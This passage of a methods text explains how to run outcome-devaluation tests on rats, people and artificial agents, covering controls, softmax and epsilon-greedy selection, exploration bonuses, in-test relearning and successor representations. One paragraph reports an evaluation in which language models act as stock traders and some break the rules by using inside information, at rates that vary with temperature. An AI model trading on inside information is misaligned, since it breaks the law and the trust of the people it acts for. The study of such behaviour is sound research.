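*Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments* (Rescorla, 1996) gives a full example of the design. Sixteen rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. For half of them, the lever earned pellets and the chain earned sugar water; for the rest, the outcomes were reversed. Both responses then earned polycose for eight days. Next, with the lever and chain out of reach, Rescorla gave the rats one original outcome followed by an injection that made them ill, and on alternate days the other outcome without an injection. Half the rats acquired an aversion to pellets and half to sugar water.

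In the extinction test, the rats made the response that had originally earned the devalued outcome less often than the other response (p < 0.05). General illness or loss of appetite would have affected both responses. The polycose phase also makes stored action values an unlikely explanation, since both responses had most recently earned the same outcome, which had not been devalued.

Rescorla offered the lever and the chain in separate ten-minute sessions, so the rats never had to choose between them. A choice test offers both at once. Time spent on one action can't be spent on the other, so even a small difference in worth can produce a clear preference.

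In an artificial agent, the experimenter can devalue the apple in one copy and the berry in another. Averaging the two results cancels any bias that is the same whichever fruit is devalued. Suppose the apple is on the left, the berry is on the right, and retraining happens to make the network go right in 70% of its choices. In the copy with the worthless apple, this looks like a preference for the intact fruit, with S = 0.70. In the copy with the worthless berry, the intact fruit is on the left, so S = 0.30. The average is 0.50, which correctly indicates no devaluation effect.

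The experimenter should also train some agents with the fruits swapped between the two actions. Suppose the devaluation phase always shows apples in the left half of the screen and berries in the right half, and the network learns to avoid the half where it saw the worthless fruit. If going left also earns apples, each of the two copies will avoid the side that leads to its worthless fruit and appear goal-directed. In an agent that learned to go right for apples, the same process produces the opposite preference, so the false effect cancels out across agents.

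The test should leave out cues that are associated with only one of the outcomes. Lingawi and colleagues found that after rats had eaten their fill of one food, the sound that signalled this food still biased them towards the lever that earned it (p < 0.05), though less than before devaluation. A picture of an apple on the test screen could likewise draw an agent towards the apple and hide part of a devaluation effect.

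### Applying total responding and preference

A general decline cannot explain pattern A, in which total responding (T) stayed at 0.90 while preference (S) rose from 0.50 to 0.89. In pattern B, T fell from 0.90 to 0.40 and S stayed at 0.50, so the test provides no evidence that the apple's worth affected the agent's choice between the fruits.

Real results are often mixed. Suppose that after devaluation the agent goes left in 5% of its moves and right in 35%. T is then 0.40 and S is 0.875. The left share has fallen from 0.45 to 0.05, a ninth of its former value. Since the left share equals T × (1 − S), this splits into two factors:

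0.05 / 0.45 = (0.40 / 0.90) × (0.125 / 0.50) = 4/9 × 1/4 = 1/9

Lower activity alone would have cut the left share to four ninths, and the change in preference cut it to a quarter of that. Reporting these factors is clearer than dividing the drop into percentage points for each process, because that division depends on which process one subtracts first.

A large general decline also makes S harder to measure. If T falls to 0.05, an agent that makes 100 moves chooses between the fruits only five times. Even if it chooses the berry four times, the result is weak evidence, because an agent with no preference would choose the berry at least four times out of five in about 19% of tests.

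One solution is a forced choice, in which the agent can only go left or right. This test suits the agent that stopped at the orchard gate. If placed inside the orchard with both fruits in reach, it should take the berry, whereas an agent that has lost interest in all fruit should have no preference. A forced choice makes T equal to 1 by design, so it can't detect a general decline. The experimenter can run the free version on one copy of the agent and the forced version on another.

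### Checking that the outcome lost its worth

If S does not rise, the devaluation may have failed. Rescorla checked for this by counting the pellets that rats left uneaten. In the last round of devaluation, rats with an aversion to pellets left an average of 4.3 out of 5, while the others left none.

Researchers can ask people for ratings. In *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT), instrumental outcome devaluation* (González, Garre-Frutos and colleagues, 2025), 58 participants tilted a virtual vending machine in either of two directions to obtain pictures of snacks. The experimenters then devalued one snack by showing a ten-second animation of cockroaches running over it. In a two-minute extinction test, participants made an average of 354 responses for the intact snack and 261 for the devalued one (p = 0.002). S was therefore about 0.58, well below the 0.89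 in pattern A.

The ratings help explain why the preference was so modest. On a scale from 0 to 7, the devalued snack's rating fell from 3.5 to 2.1, while the intact snack's stayed at 3.9. The devalued snack had lost some of its appeal, so participants had a reason to favour the intact one but not to stop responding for the devalued one. They also had little at stake, since the snacks were only pictures and their pay depended on a separate attention task. Without the ratings, one might have attributed the remaining responses for the devalued snack entirely to habit. The experiment had no comparable test before devaluation, so it cannot show whether total responding changed.

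A consumption check can measure how much value an apple still has for an artificial agent after devaluation. The experimenter lets the agent choose between the apple and berries of different sizes, without having to go left or right to reach them. If the agent still takes the apple over a tenth of a berry, the apple has kept some of its value, and the experimenter should expect a smaller change in the choice test than if the apple had become worthless.

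The consumption check can teach the agent about the outcome. Animal researchers therefore often run it after the extinction test, but by then satiety may have begun to wear off. Experimenters can avoid both problems with an artificial agent by running the check on one copy of the agent and the choice test on another.

### Measuring unrelated abilities

A drop in T can reflect lower motivation or lost skill. To check for lost skill, the experimenter can compare how the devalued agent and a copy saved before the devaluation perform on tasks unrelated to the devalued outcome.

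Rescorla's experiment included a measure of this kind, although for another purpose. The rats could also poke their nose into a hole or pull a handle, and only one of these responses earned polycose. Rescorla switched the rewarded response halfway through training. At the end of training, 89% of nose pokes and handle pulls were correct. After the ten days of devaluation, this fell to 77% (p < 0.01), although polycose had never been paired with illness.

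Rescorla had added the two responses to find out whether earlier learning recovers with time. A partial return to the earlier rule would explain the decline. The illness could also have made the rats less accurate in general. A group that went through the same ten days without illness would have helped separate these explanations.

For the fruit agent, a suitable task is to fetch a nut, whose value has not changed, along a path as long as the one to the apple. If the original copy succeeds in 90% of its attempts and the devalued agent in 88%, lost skill cannot explain a large drop in apple collecting. If the devalued agent succeeds in only 35%, it may have lost the ability to follow the path. The task has to use the same skills as the trained actions, because a network could still recognise colours after losing the ability to navigate a maze. For a language model, a suitable task is a harmless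 one that uses the same software tools, with refusals counted separately.

### Training with a choice can keep behaviour goal-directed

The two-outcome design may change what it is supposed to measure. In a 2010 experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson, rats trained extensively with two levers that were available at the same time and earned different foods remained sensitive to devaluation. Other rats worked on a single lever and received the second food without working for it. These rats developed a habit, although they too regularly experienced both foods.

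Keramati and colleagues offer an explanation based on the cost of planning. In their model, a habit system stores an estimate of each action's value along with its uncertainty. The agent works out an action's value by planning only if

expected benefit of knowing the value > average reward per second × seconds spent planning

Suppose planning takes half a second and the agent earns 0.1 in reward per second, so planning forgoes 0.05 in reward. The berry action is worth 1.0, and the apple action is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 1.2. If the agent would otherwise take the berry, learning that the apple is worth 1.2 would gain it 0.2, and learning that it is worth 0.8 would gain it nothing. The expected benefit is 0.1, more than the 0.05 forgone, so planning is worthwhile. If the berry action were worth 2.0, neither apple value would change the choice, so planning would have no benefit and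 the agent would rely on its stored values.

In the simulations by Keramati and colleagues, agents with a single lever were sensitive to devaluation after 40 training trials but not after 240. Agents with two levers and equally valuable outcomes were still sensitive after 240. The model predicts that these agents would also lose their sensitivity with extended training if the outcomes differed enough in value.

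*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reproduces Kosaki and Dickinson's finding with a different mechanism. In 500 simulated agents with extensive two-lever training, the habits for the two responses competed, and both stayed at moderate strength, too weak to override the loss of value. Because two different models fit the result, it does not show which mechanism is at work in rats.

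An experiment with unequal outcomes fits Keramati and colleagues' prediction. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020) trained 20 rats to choose between a lever for water sweetened with saccharin and a lever for cocaine. The rats chose cocaine only 27% of the time. Half of them then drank their fill of saccharin solution, while the other half had plain water. In the extinction test, both groups pressed the saccharin lever more, and to the same extent. Afterwards the sated rats drank less saccharin than the others, so the devaluation had worked. Devaluing saccharin through illness did not change the rats' choices either, even though it cut their drinking from about 27 to 4 millilitres.

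The experiment does not isolate the difference in value as the cause, because one of the outcomes was a drug and only the preferred outcome was ever devalued. But it does show that a choice between two outcomes does not guarantee goal-directed behaviour. These rats also strongly favoured one lever from the start, so a fixed baseline of 0.50 would have been misleading. This is why S should be compared with its level in an untouched control.

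A choice may not be necessary either. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, trained rats with two levers that earned different outcomes but appeared one at a time, in alternating five-minute periods. One group could earn a reward every 90 seconds on average, collected about 470, and pressed less for the outcome paired with illness (p < 0.01). The other group could earn one every 15 seconds, collected about 1,400, and showed no significant effect (p = 0.64). When the levers delivered rewards again, both groups pressed less for the devalued outcome, so the second group had acquired the aversion too.

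In a follow-up experiment, Hu and colleagues swapped the totals, so that the rats with frequent rewards collected about 470 rewards and those with infrequent rewards about 1,400. Devaluation now reduced pressing overall (p = 0.004), with no significant difference between the groups. Hu and colleagues conclude that habits formed only when frequent rewards came with extensive training. However, the evidence that the groups differed in the original experiment is modest, because the interaction was not significant (p = 0.09).

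These findings limit what a choice test can show about an agent that normally has only one way to earn reward. If the experimenter adds a second action during training, the resulting agent may plan where the original would have acted from habit. To test the original agent, it is better to leave its training unchanged and use the control from Adams and Dickinson's experiment. One copy of the agent learns that the fruit it earns is worthless, and the other learns this about a fruit it has met but never had to work for. The tests of unrelated abilities can then partly replace the second action as a check for general decline.

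### When one-lever and two-lever tests disagree

The number of levers at the test can also affect the conclusion. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained rats on a single lever for 2, 8 or 16 daily sessions, and continued the last group to 31 sessions. Before one extinction test, the rats had an hour of free access to the pellets they had been earning, and before another, to ordinary chow. Because they ate before both tests, a full stomach alone should not have produced a difference, but the match was imperfect because they ate significantly different amounts of the two foods.

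Devaluation lowered pressing significantly after 16 sessions (p < 0.001), but not after 2 (p = 0.99), 8 (p = 0.38) or 31 (p = 0.18). The result after 31 sessions fits the usual account that habits form with practice, but one would expect rats to be goal-directed after 2 or 8 sessions.

Iguchi and colleagues then gave the rats a test without devaluation, offering the trained lever together with one that had never produced a reward. After 2 sessions, the rats did not significantly favour the trained lever (p = 0.12). After 31, they pressed it almost exclusively. The devaluation test had given the same result at both stages, but behaviour in the two-lever test differed greatly between them. Iguchi and colleagues suggest that the rats with little training were still exploring.

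Part of the early result has a simpler possible explanation. After eating the pellets, the rats with 2, 8 and 16 sessions pressed at similar rates. After eating chow, the rats with fewer sessions pressed less than those with 16. The rats with less training may therefore have pressed too little, even after chow, for the test to show a drop caused by devaluation.

Unlike in the choice test described above, the second lever in this two-lever test had no outcome of its own, so the test measures whether the rat distinguishes a trained action from an untrained one. Adding such a test is useful for artificial agents too. If an agent goes left, right and in an untrained direction equally often before any devaluation, it has not yet learned the actions, and an S of 0.50 after devaluation cannot be evidence of habit.

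### Outcomes that the agent does not distinguish

Devaluing the apple can only produce a preference for the berry if the agent represents the two fruits differently. If both were always worth 1 in training, the network had little reason to learn the difference. Suppose it represents the apple by a list of numbers a and the berry by a list b, each of length 1, and calculates worth as V(x) = w · x, the sum of the products of the weights w and the numbers in x. Retraining on apples alone shifts the weights along a. If this lowers the apple's worth by 1, the new weights are w − a, and the berry's worth becomes

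V(b) = w · b − a · b = 1 − a · b

If the representations have nothing in common, a · b is 0 and the berry keeps its full worth. If they are very similar, with a · b = 0.9, the berry's worth falls to 0.1 even though the agent never encountered a worthless berry. The agent then has little reason to go for either fruit. T may drop sharply while S rises only slightly, even if the agent chooses entirely by consequences.

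Including berries with their normal reward in the devaluation phase can solve this problem. Retraining then has to produce weights that give the apple a worth of 0 and the berry a worth of 1, and such weights exist as long as a and b are not identical. Rescorla's rats had comparable experience, since they received the other food without illness on alternate days. If a and b are identical, retraining can devalue one fruit without the other only if it also changes how the network represents them.

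Experimenters can detect the problem by offering the agent both fruits directly, after the devaluation. If it takes apples and berries equally often, it may not distinguish them, or may not have registered the change in value. In either case, experimenters cannot tell from its choice between left and right whether it acts from habit. They can fix this by varying the value of the fruits during training, as Watson and colleagues did with their outcomes, and then repeating the test.

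## Exploration and action-selection rules that create or hide an effect

An agent may distinguish apples from berries, register that apples are now worthless, and still choose apples fairly often. Its behaviour depends on both its values and its action-selection rule, the procedure that turns values into actions. A designer can change this rule without altering what the agent has learned. In language models, for example, a setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next piece of text. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that temperature changes how the system uses the probabilities the model has already computed, not what the model knows.

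A devaluation test usually records only actions, so the same loss of value can look like a large effect, a small one or none, depending on the rule the agent uses to choose actions. Many of these rules also make the agent explore by trying actions that don't currently look best in order to learn about them. Exploration can change behaviour even when no outcome has lost value.

### One loss of value, three effect sizes

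Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, describes two common rules. Under softmax, the probability of an action rises smoothly with its value Q:

P(a) = e^(Q(a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(b)/τ)

The sum runs over all available actions b, and τ is the temperature. The agent nearly always takes the best action when τ is low and chooses almost at random when τ is high.

Before devaluation, the apple and the berry are both worth 1, so a softmax agent that can only go left or right has a preference (S) of 0.50 at every temperature. Once the apple is worth 0, the agent picks the berry with probability 0.98 at a temperature of 0.25, 0.73 at a temperature of 1, and 0.55 at a temperature of 5. An experimenter might call the agent goal-directed at a temperature of 0.25 and habitual at a temperature of 5, although its values are the same in both cases.

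The other rule, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest value, but with probability ε it picks at random from all the actions. With two actions and an ε of 0.1, the agent chooses the berry 95% of the time once the apple is worthless. It would do the same if the apple's value had only fallen from 1 to 0.9, so the size of the effect does not reflect how much value the apple lost.

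### Greedy choice, ceilings and floors

A greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest value, can completely hide a loss of value. Suppose going left earns an apple worth 0.5 and a nut worth 1.5, while going right earns a berry worth 1. Making the apple worthless lowers the value of going left from 2 to 1.5. A greedy agent always goes left both before and after the change, even if it has updated its values correctly. The table compares this agent with softmax agents that have the same values.

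| Rule | Left before | Left after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.109 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.025 |

The drop is largest at a moderate temperature. At a temperature of 5, choices are so random that the difference in value has little effect. At 0.1, there is a ceiling effect because the agent favors left so strongly that even a substantial loss of value barely changes its probability. A floor effect is the opposite case, in which the agent takes the action so rarely before devaluation that it can hardly take it less often afterwards.

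A ceiling on choice probability can make long training look as if it has produced a habit. Suppose devaluing the apple lowers the log-odds of going left, ln(P / (1 − P)), by 2 in two agents. The first agent, which had brief training, drops from going left in 90% of its moves to 55%. The second, which had long training, drops only from 99.9% to 99.3%. Only the first shows a clear devaluation effect, even though the log-odds fell equally in both.

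*Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) compared greedy selection with random sampling from a policy's probabilities and found similar results. It attributes this partly to training, which can make one action so dominant that sampling nearly always selects it too.

### Tests with and without randomness

Developers often train an agent with random choices and then evaluate it without them. Jensen describes this practice for agents that learn action values, and *Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) describes a similar one for agents with a separate policy network.

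Switching from softmax action selection in training to greedy selection at test can create a false devaluation effect. Suppose an agent values left at 0.9 and right at 1. Under softmax at a temperature of 1, it goes left in about 48% of its moves during training. Under greedy selection at test, it never goes left. The share of left moves therefore falls from 48% to zero, although no outcome has changed in value.

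Sampling temperature can greatly change how often a language model shows a behaviour. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested seven models in a published scenario where the model acts as a stock trader and can use inside information. They ran each model 300 times at every temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke them at any of these temperatures.

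If a devaluation test made the trading profit in this scenario worthless, DeepSeek's rule-breaking rate could fall by at most 5.3 percentage points at temperature 0, compared with 53.3 at temperature 0.6. The rate could not fall at all for the three models that never broke the rules, so their behaviour could not show whether the profit mattered to them.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical results either. Libert and colleagues found that repeated batches of 300 runs differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, and lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that small numerical differences and the way a server groups requests can alter a model's probabilities before sampling.

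The selection rule can also change how often an agent acts at all. *Scrouting* (2026) tested an agent that searches a code repository for the files a task requires. On 450 tasks, it found the right files at a rate of 0.11 with greedy selection and 0.31 with sampling at a temperature of 0.9. Most of the gain came from declaring a result more often:

greedy: 0.213 × 0.517 = 0.11

sampled: 0.718 × 0.426 = 0.31

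Sampling made the agent declare a result more than three times as often, but the declared results covered the right files slightly less well. In a devaluation test, a similar change in the action-selection rule could raise or lower total responding (T) and look like a change in motivation.

Greedy evaluation can also exaggerate differences between agents. In *The Latent Bridge*, Li and Shi (2026) compared two ways for a slow reasoning model to advise a fast model playing Atari games: as text, or as numbers fed directly into the fast model's network. With greedy selection, the numerical channel appeared to do better than text in four of seven games. When each channel used the selection rule that had worked best for it in separate runs, the numerical channel did better in two.

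Li and Shi trace part of the problem to games in which greedy selection produced the same sequence of moves in every episode. The numerical advice often varied too little to change which action ranked first, though enough to shift a sampled distribution. Twelve identical episodes then provide no more information than one. Likewise, if a greedy agent in a devaluation test goes left in all 100 copies of the same situation, the experimenter has observed only one decision.

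### Novelty and entropy bonuses

Some agents explore by adding a bonus to actions they have rarely taken. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a standard form, β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a given situation and β is a constant. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a greedy agent that includes these bonuses in its values will lean towards actions it is less certain about.

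Suppose β is 1 and an agent has gone left 400 times and right 25 times. The counts could become this uneven if the experimenter offered only the left action for much of training. Left is worth 1.0 and right 0.9, but the bonuses reverse their order:

left: 1.0 + 1/√400 = 1.05

right: 0.9 + 1/√25 = 1.10

When the test offers both actions, the agent goes right. If its values stay fixed and its counts keep rising, it goes right 20 times in a row before the bonus for right shrinks enough that left scores higher again. A test of 20 moves would therefore give an S of 1.00 even though nothing was devalued.

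The devaluation phase can make counts uneven. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a bonus based on how often the agent has observed something, rather than how often it has acted. An agent with this kind of bonus might encounter hundreds of apples and no berries during devaluation. Berries would then be relatively novel, which could draw the agent towards them even if apples had kept their value. A sham copy that encounters the same number of apples, still rewarding, would show the same shift, but an untouched copy would not.

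An exploration bonus in the selection rule can affect the test directly, even with frozen weights, while a bonus in the training reward has a lasting influence on what the agent has learned. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, trained language models on simple choice games and gave an extra reward of 1 for each untried action. The share of available actions that the models tried rose from 50% to 70%. Removing the bonus before a test would not necessarily remove the trained tendency to explore.

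An entropy bonus encourages exploration in a different way. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, and the bonus adds α times this amount to the reward in training. For a single choice, the policy that maximises expected value plus bonus is

P(a) = e^(Q(a)/α) / Σ e^(Q(b)/α)

This is softmax with α in place of the temperature. Agents trained with an α of 0.25, 1 or 5 would therefore ideally choose the berry with the same probabilities as before (0.98, 0.73 and 0.55), but the randomness is now stored in the weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers usually add randomness to value-based agents from outside, whereas in agents that learn a policy directly it can be part of the policy.

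An entropy bonus can also reduce responding if training continues while apples give no reward. The bonus is then the only part of the objective that updates can still increase, so they push the policy's action probabilities towards equality. An agent that used to go left in 90% of its moves may drift towards choosing all its actions equally often, even if it never learned that left leads to apples.

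A sham copy whose apples stay rewarding does not control for the effect of the entropy bonus, because reward still counteracts the bonus in that copy. A better comparison is the control from Adams and Dickinson's experiment, in which a different fruit is devalued and the agent is equally unrewarded. The simplest precaution is to switch off the entropy bonus for every copy during the devaluation phase.

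### Relearning during the test

If the test still delivers the devalued outcome, a model-free agent quickly switches to an alternative with a similar stored value. Suppose it has stored values of 1 for left and 0.85 for right, a greedy rule and a learning rate of 0.1. Two worthless apples lower the value of left to 0.81, and the agent goes right from the third move on. Over 100 moves, S is 0.98, the same as for the softmax agent with a temperature of 0.25 whose values reflected the apple's devaluation from the start.

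Rats show the same difference between acting on stored knowledge and learning from new results. In *Stimulus control of habits*, some rats acquired an aversion to the sugar pellets they had earned by pressing levers. In an extinction test, they pressed as much as rats that still liked the pellets (p > 0.40). When pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others (p < 0.001). An experimenter who ran only the second test could easily have concluded that the original behaviour was goal-directed.

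*Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes a session that measured pressing for 5 minutes when it earned nothing, then for 25 minutes when it earned food. The same design works for artificial agents. An agent that changes its behaviour only in the second part has probably learned from the test.

Withholding outcomes during the test can hide a real effect, because the agent may learn that its actions no longer produce anything. Suppose a planning agent assigns a value of 0 to the apple on the left and 1 to the berry on the right, and chooses between them using softmax with a temperature of 0.25. Each time it goes right and gets no berry, it lowers its estimate of that action's value by 10%. Its probability of going right falls from 0.98 to 0.80 after ten such moves and to 0.62 after twenty. An average over the whole test would understate its initial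 preference.

*Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior* uses an extinction index to measure the decline in responding within a session separately from the devaluation effect. The index is the response rate in the second half of the test divided by the sum of the rates in both halves. A value of 0.5 means no decline, and lower values mean responding fell.

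An agent with frozen weights can also relearn through its memory or context. Jensen trained a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, on many games with two options that paid out with different probabilities. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs. After training, it could try both options in a new game and settle on the better one without changing its weights.

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) kept a language model's weights frozen and put records of its earlier attempts at related tasks in its context. Across 109 tasks in four environments, the best way of selecting these records raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%.

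The part that changes may also be outside the language model. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, paired a frozen model with a searchable store of lessons from earlier conversations. A verdict of correct or incorrect after each conversation was enough to raise success to 1.6 times the baseline. The authors work for the company that makes the memory system. *OLIVIA* (2026) keeps the language model frozen but updates a small layer that selects actions. Experimenters testing such agents have to freeze or reset the store or the decision layer too.

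Researchers disagree about how much language models learn from rewards in their context. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that they perform reinforcement learning in context. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found that models improved almost as much when the rewards in their records were random or missing. The models kept most of the improvement even when the rewards were reversed, so that the best attempts were marked as the worst. This is good evidence that improvement alone does not show learning from reward.

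A record of past actions in a model's context can also hide a devaluation effect, because the model may repeat those actions. Kwon and colleagues found that showing a model ten earlier attempts raised the share of new attempts that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. The tendency varies between models. In a test by Schmied and colleagues, a model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent action in its context 96% of the time, compared with 14% for one with 27 billion. If the record contains mostly left moves, a model may keep going left even after the apple there is devalued.

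### Controls for the selection rule

Analysing the agent's first choice in the test is the best protection against relearning, because the agent makes that choice before it has experienced any result. Mirtaheri and colleagues applied this principle by scoring 16 parallel attempts at each new task before the model could learn from any of them. In a devaluation test, the experimenter can run many copies of the agent, record each copy's first choice, and analyse those choices separately from later ones.

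The number of copies needed to detect the effect of devaluation depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, devaluation raises the probability of choosing the berry from 0.50 to 0.73. With 100 devalued and 100 sham copies, this difference is about 3.5 times its standard error. At a temperature of 5, the probability rises only from 0.50 to 0.55, and each group needs about 800 copies for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

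A language model's first choice can still depend on what came before it. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gave models game histories from different sources and asked for their next choice. The results varied so much with the source that they did not reliably show whether a model was too greedy or too random. Experimenters should therefore give the devalued and sham copies the same histories and repeat the test with several different ones.

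If the test withholds outcomes and uses a signal that the agent learned in training to mean that rewards are hidden, the agent's later choices aren't affected by direct feedback about the apple. The sham copies need the same selection rule as the devalued copies, including the same temperature, bonus and visit counts. Researchers can then use the sham copies to detect a shift caused by novelty or by a change of rule, but not an effect that a ceiling hides in both groups.

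Reporting results at several temperatures can reveal effects hidden by a ceiling. If an agent shows no effect under a greedy rule but a clear one at a moderate temperature, the greedy rule was probably hiding a change. With frozen weights and no feedback, the experimenter can run copies of the same agent at each temperature without retraining.

It is more informative still to read the action probabilities or stored values directly. For two actions under softmax, the temperature and the probabilities give the difference in value:

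Q(left) − Q(right) = τ × ln(P(left) / P(right))

In the apple and nut example, this difference falls from 1 to 0.5 at every temperature in the table, although the change in behaviour ranges from 0.007 to 0.150. For a policy trained without explicit values, the log-odds still show the shift towards or away from an action, but not in units of reward.

When a language model reasons before acting, the probability it gives to "left" at the end of one chain of reasoning applies only to that chain. Hydari and Iqbal show how a small difference in an early word can lead to a different action and then to different results. The experimenter therefore has to sample many chains of reasoning and average the action probabilities that follow.

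Researchers need to observe an agent's choices even if they know its values. Schmied and colleagues asked a model to calculate which option a standard exploration rule would select and then to act on the result. It identified the right option in 87% of cases. In those cases, it took that option only 21% of the time and took the best option it had already tried 58% of the time. In a devaluation test, a model could work out correctly that apples are worthless and still go left to get them.

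Behaviour that follows a pattern can look random to an experimenter who doesn't know the selection rule. An agent that strictly alternates between left and right has an S of 0.50, as does one that chooses by coin flip. In *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024) distinguished such cases by training a flexible neural network to predict an agent's choices and comparing it with the researcher's own model. If the network predicts better, the agent's behaviour has structure that the researcher's model misses. In simulations with three kinds of agent, this comparison correctly classified about 86% of the simulated agents as following the researcher's model or a different one.

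## Learning methods that pass devaluation tests without planning

Suppose a devaluation effect survives all the controls described so far. The sham copy behaves as before, total responding holds steady, and the agent prefers the intact fruit from its first choice. The apple's loss of worth then very probably changed what the agent did. This does not establish that the agent worked out, at the moment of choice, that left leads to an apple and that apples are now worthless. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes, however, that researchers have traditionally treated success in revaluation tests as a measure of model-based learning.

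An agent can pass a devaluation test without planning at the time of the choice. It can make its predictions long before and store them in a form that lets a change in an outcome's value alter its action at once. It can also pass by revising its stored values between the devaluation and the test, by following a goal that someone else has set, or by having practised responding to this kind of change.

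### Stored predictions of future visits

The successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993, is a table of predictions about where an agent will end up. The entry M(s, a, s′) is the number of visits the agent expects to make to situation s′ after taking action a in situation s, with later visits counting for less. The agent separately learns R(s′), the reward it gets in each situation, and combines the two:

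Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × R(s′)

The fruit example needs an extra step to show what this can and cannot do. The agent now starts at a fork. The left path ends at an apple and the right path at a berry. Episodes are short, so the numbers below leave out discounting. After training, the agent has stored these predictions for its two actions at the fork:

| Action at the fork | Left path | Right path | Apple | Berry |
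|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The paths themselves give no reward and each fruit is worth 1, so both actions have a value of 1. The experimenter then gives the agent worthless apples away from the fork, and R(apple) falls to 0:

Q(left) = 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

Q(right) = 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

The agent goes right at the next opportunity without first retracing the left path to its end. It reads two rows of stored numbers and multiplies them by the current rewards. *Reward Bases* calls this "instantaneous reward revaluation".

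Carvalho and colleagues distinguish a predictive model, which an agent can run forward to answer almost any question about the future if it has enough time, from a predictive representation, which stores precomputed answers to certain questions. The successor representation is a predictive representation. An agent that uses it needs about as little computation to choose an action as a model-free agent does, but it needs more memory. In a maze with 1,000 locations, a table of visits from every location to every other has a million entries.

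The agent can learn M by trial and error, much as a model-free agent learns action values. After each move, it adjusts its prediction for every situation x:

M(s, a, x) ← M(s, a, x) + η × [1(s′ = x) + γM(s′, a′, x) − M(s, a, x)]

The term 1(s′ = x) is 1 if the agent has just arrived at x and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the agent's next action. The update is the same kind as before, with visits in place of rewards. It changes only the row for the action the agent has just taken, which experimenters can use to detect the method.

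### Swapping the routes

The experimenter next swaps the routes, so that the left path ends at the berry and the right path at the apple. The apple is still worthless and the berry is still worth 1. The experimenter places the agent on each path in turn, beyond the fork, and lets it walk to the end. The agent learns that the left path leads to a berry. But it has not gone left from the fork since the swap, so the row for that action still predicts an apple. At the fork, Q(left) is still 0 and Q(right) is still 1, so the agent goes right and gets the worthless apple.

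A model-based agent that had learned the same two facts would go left. It stores each step separately, so when choosing, it would combine "left leads to the left path" with "the left path leads to a berry". Unlike devaluation, this test, route revaluation (usually called transition revaluation in the literature), can distinguish the two agents.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, ran a reward test and a route test on simulated agents in a maze. In the reward test, an agent first wandered at random, and the experimenters then placed it repeatedly on a new reward so that it learned about the reward. In the route test, the agent learned a route to a reward, and the experimenters then put it next to a new barrier on that route until it learned that the passage was closed. The agent with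 a stored successor representation passed the reward test on its first trip from the starting position, but in the route test it headed for the barrier.

A simpler agent, which stored the value of each location and looked one step ahead, failed both tests. Russek and colleagues report that no way of tuning the agents lets a failing method pass, although some settings make a successful method fail.

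The test has to use the agent's first choice at the fork, or withhold the results of its choices. With a learning rate of 0.1, seven trips in each direction are enough for the stored predictions to favour left. Some other simple rules can also produce the same choices as planning when the agent chooses repeatedly and gets feedback.

### How people respond to the two changes

In a 2017 study that Carvalho and colleagues review, Ida Momennejad and colleagues gave people both tests. Participants watched two sequences of three pictures, one ending in a high reward and the other in a low one. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences. In some games the researchers had swapped the two rewards, and in others they had swapped the connections between the second and third pictures. Participants then said which of the two starting pictures they preferred.

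Among the 58 people in the analysis, preferences shifted more after the reward change than after the route change (p < 0.01). A pure planner should handle both equally well. But the route change still shifted preferences much more than a control condition in which nothing changed (p < 0.001), whereas a pure successor representation predicts no shift after a route change. A mixture of the two methods fitted the data best. People also took longer to answer after a route change, as expected if they sometimes fell back on slower planning.

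A planner that learns about routes more slowly than about rewards could produce the same difference. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulated one, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. After three experiences, such an agent has learned 99.9% of a change in reward but only 66% of a change in route. If it chooses between the fruits by softmax at a temperature of 0.25, it makes the right choice 98% of the time after the reward change and 78% after the route change. An experimenter could mistake this gap for partial reliance on a successor representation.

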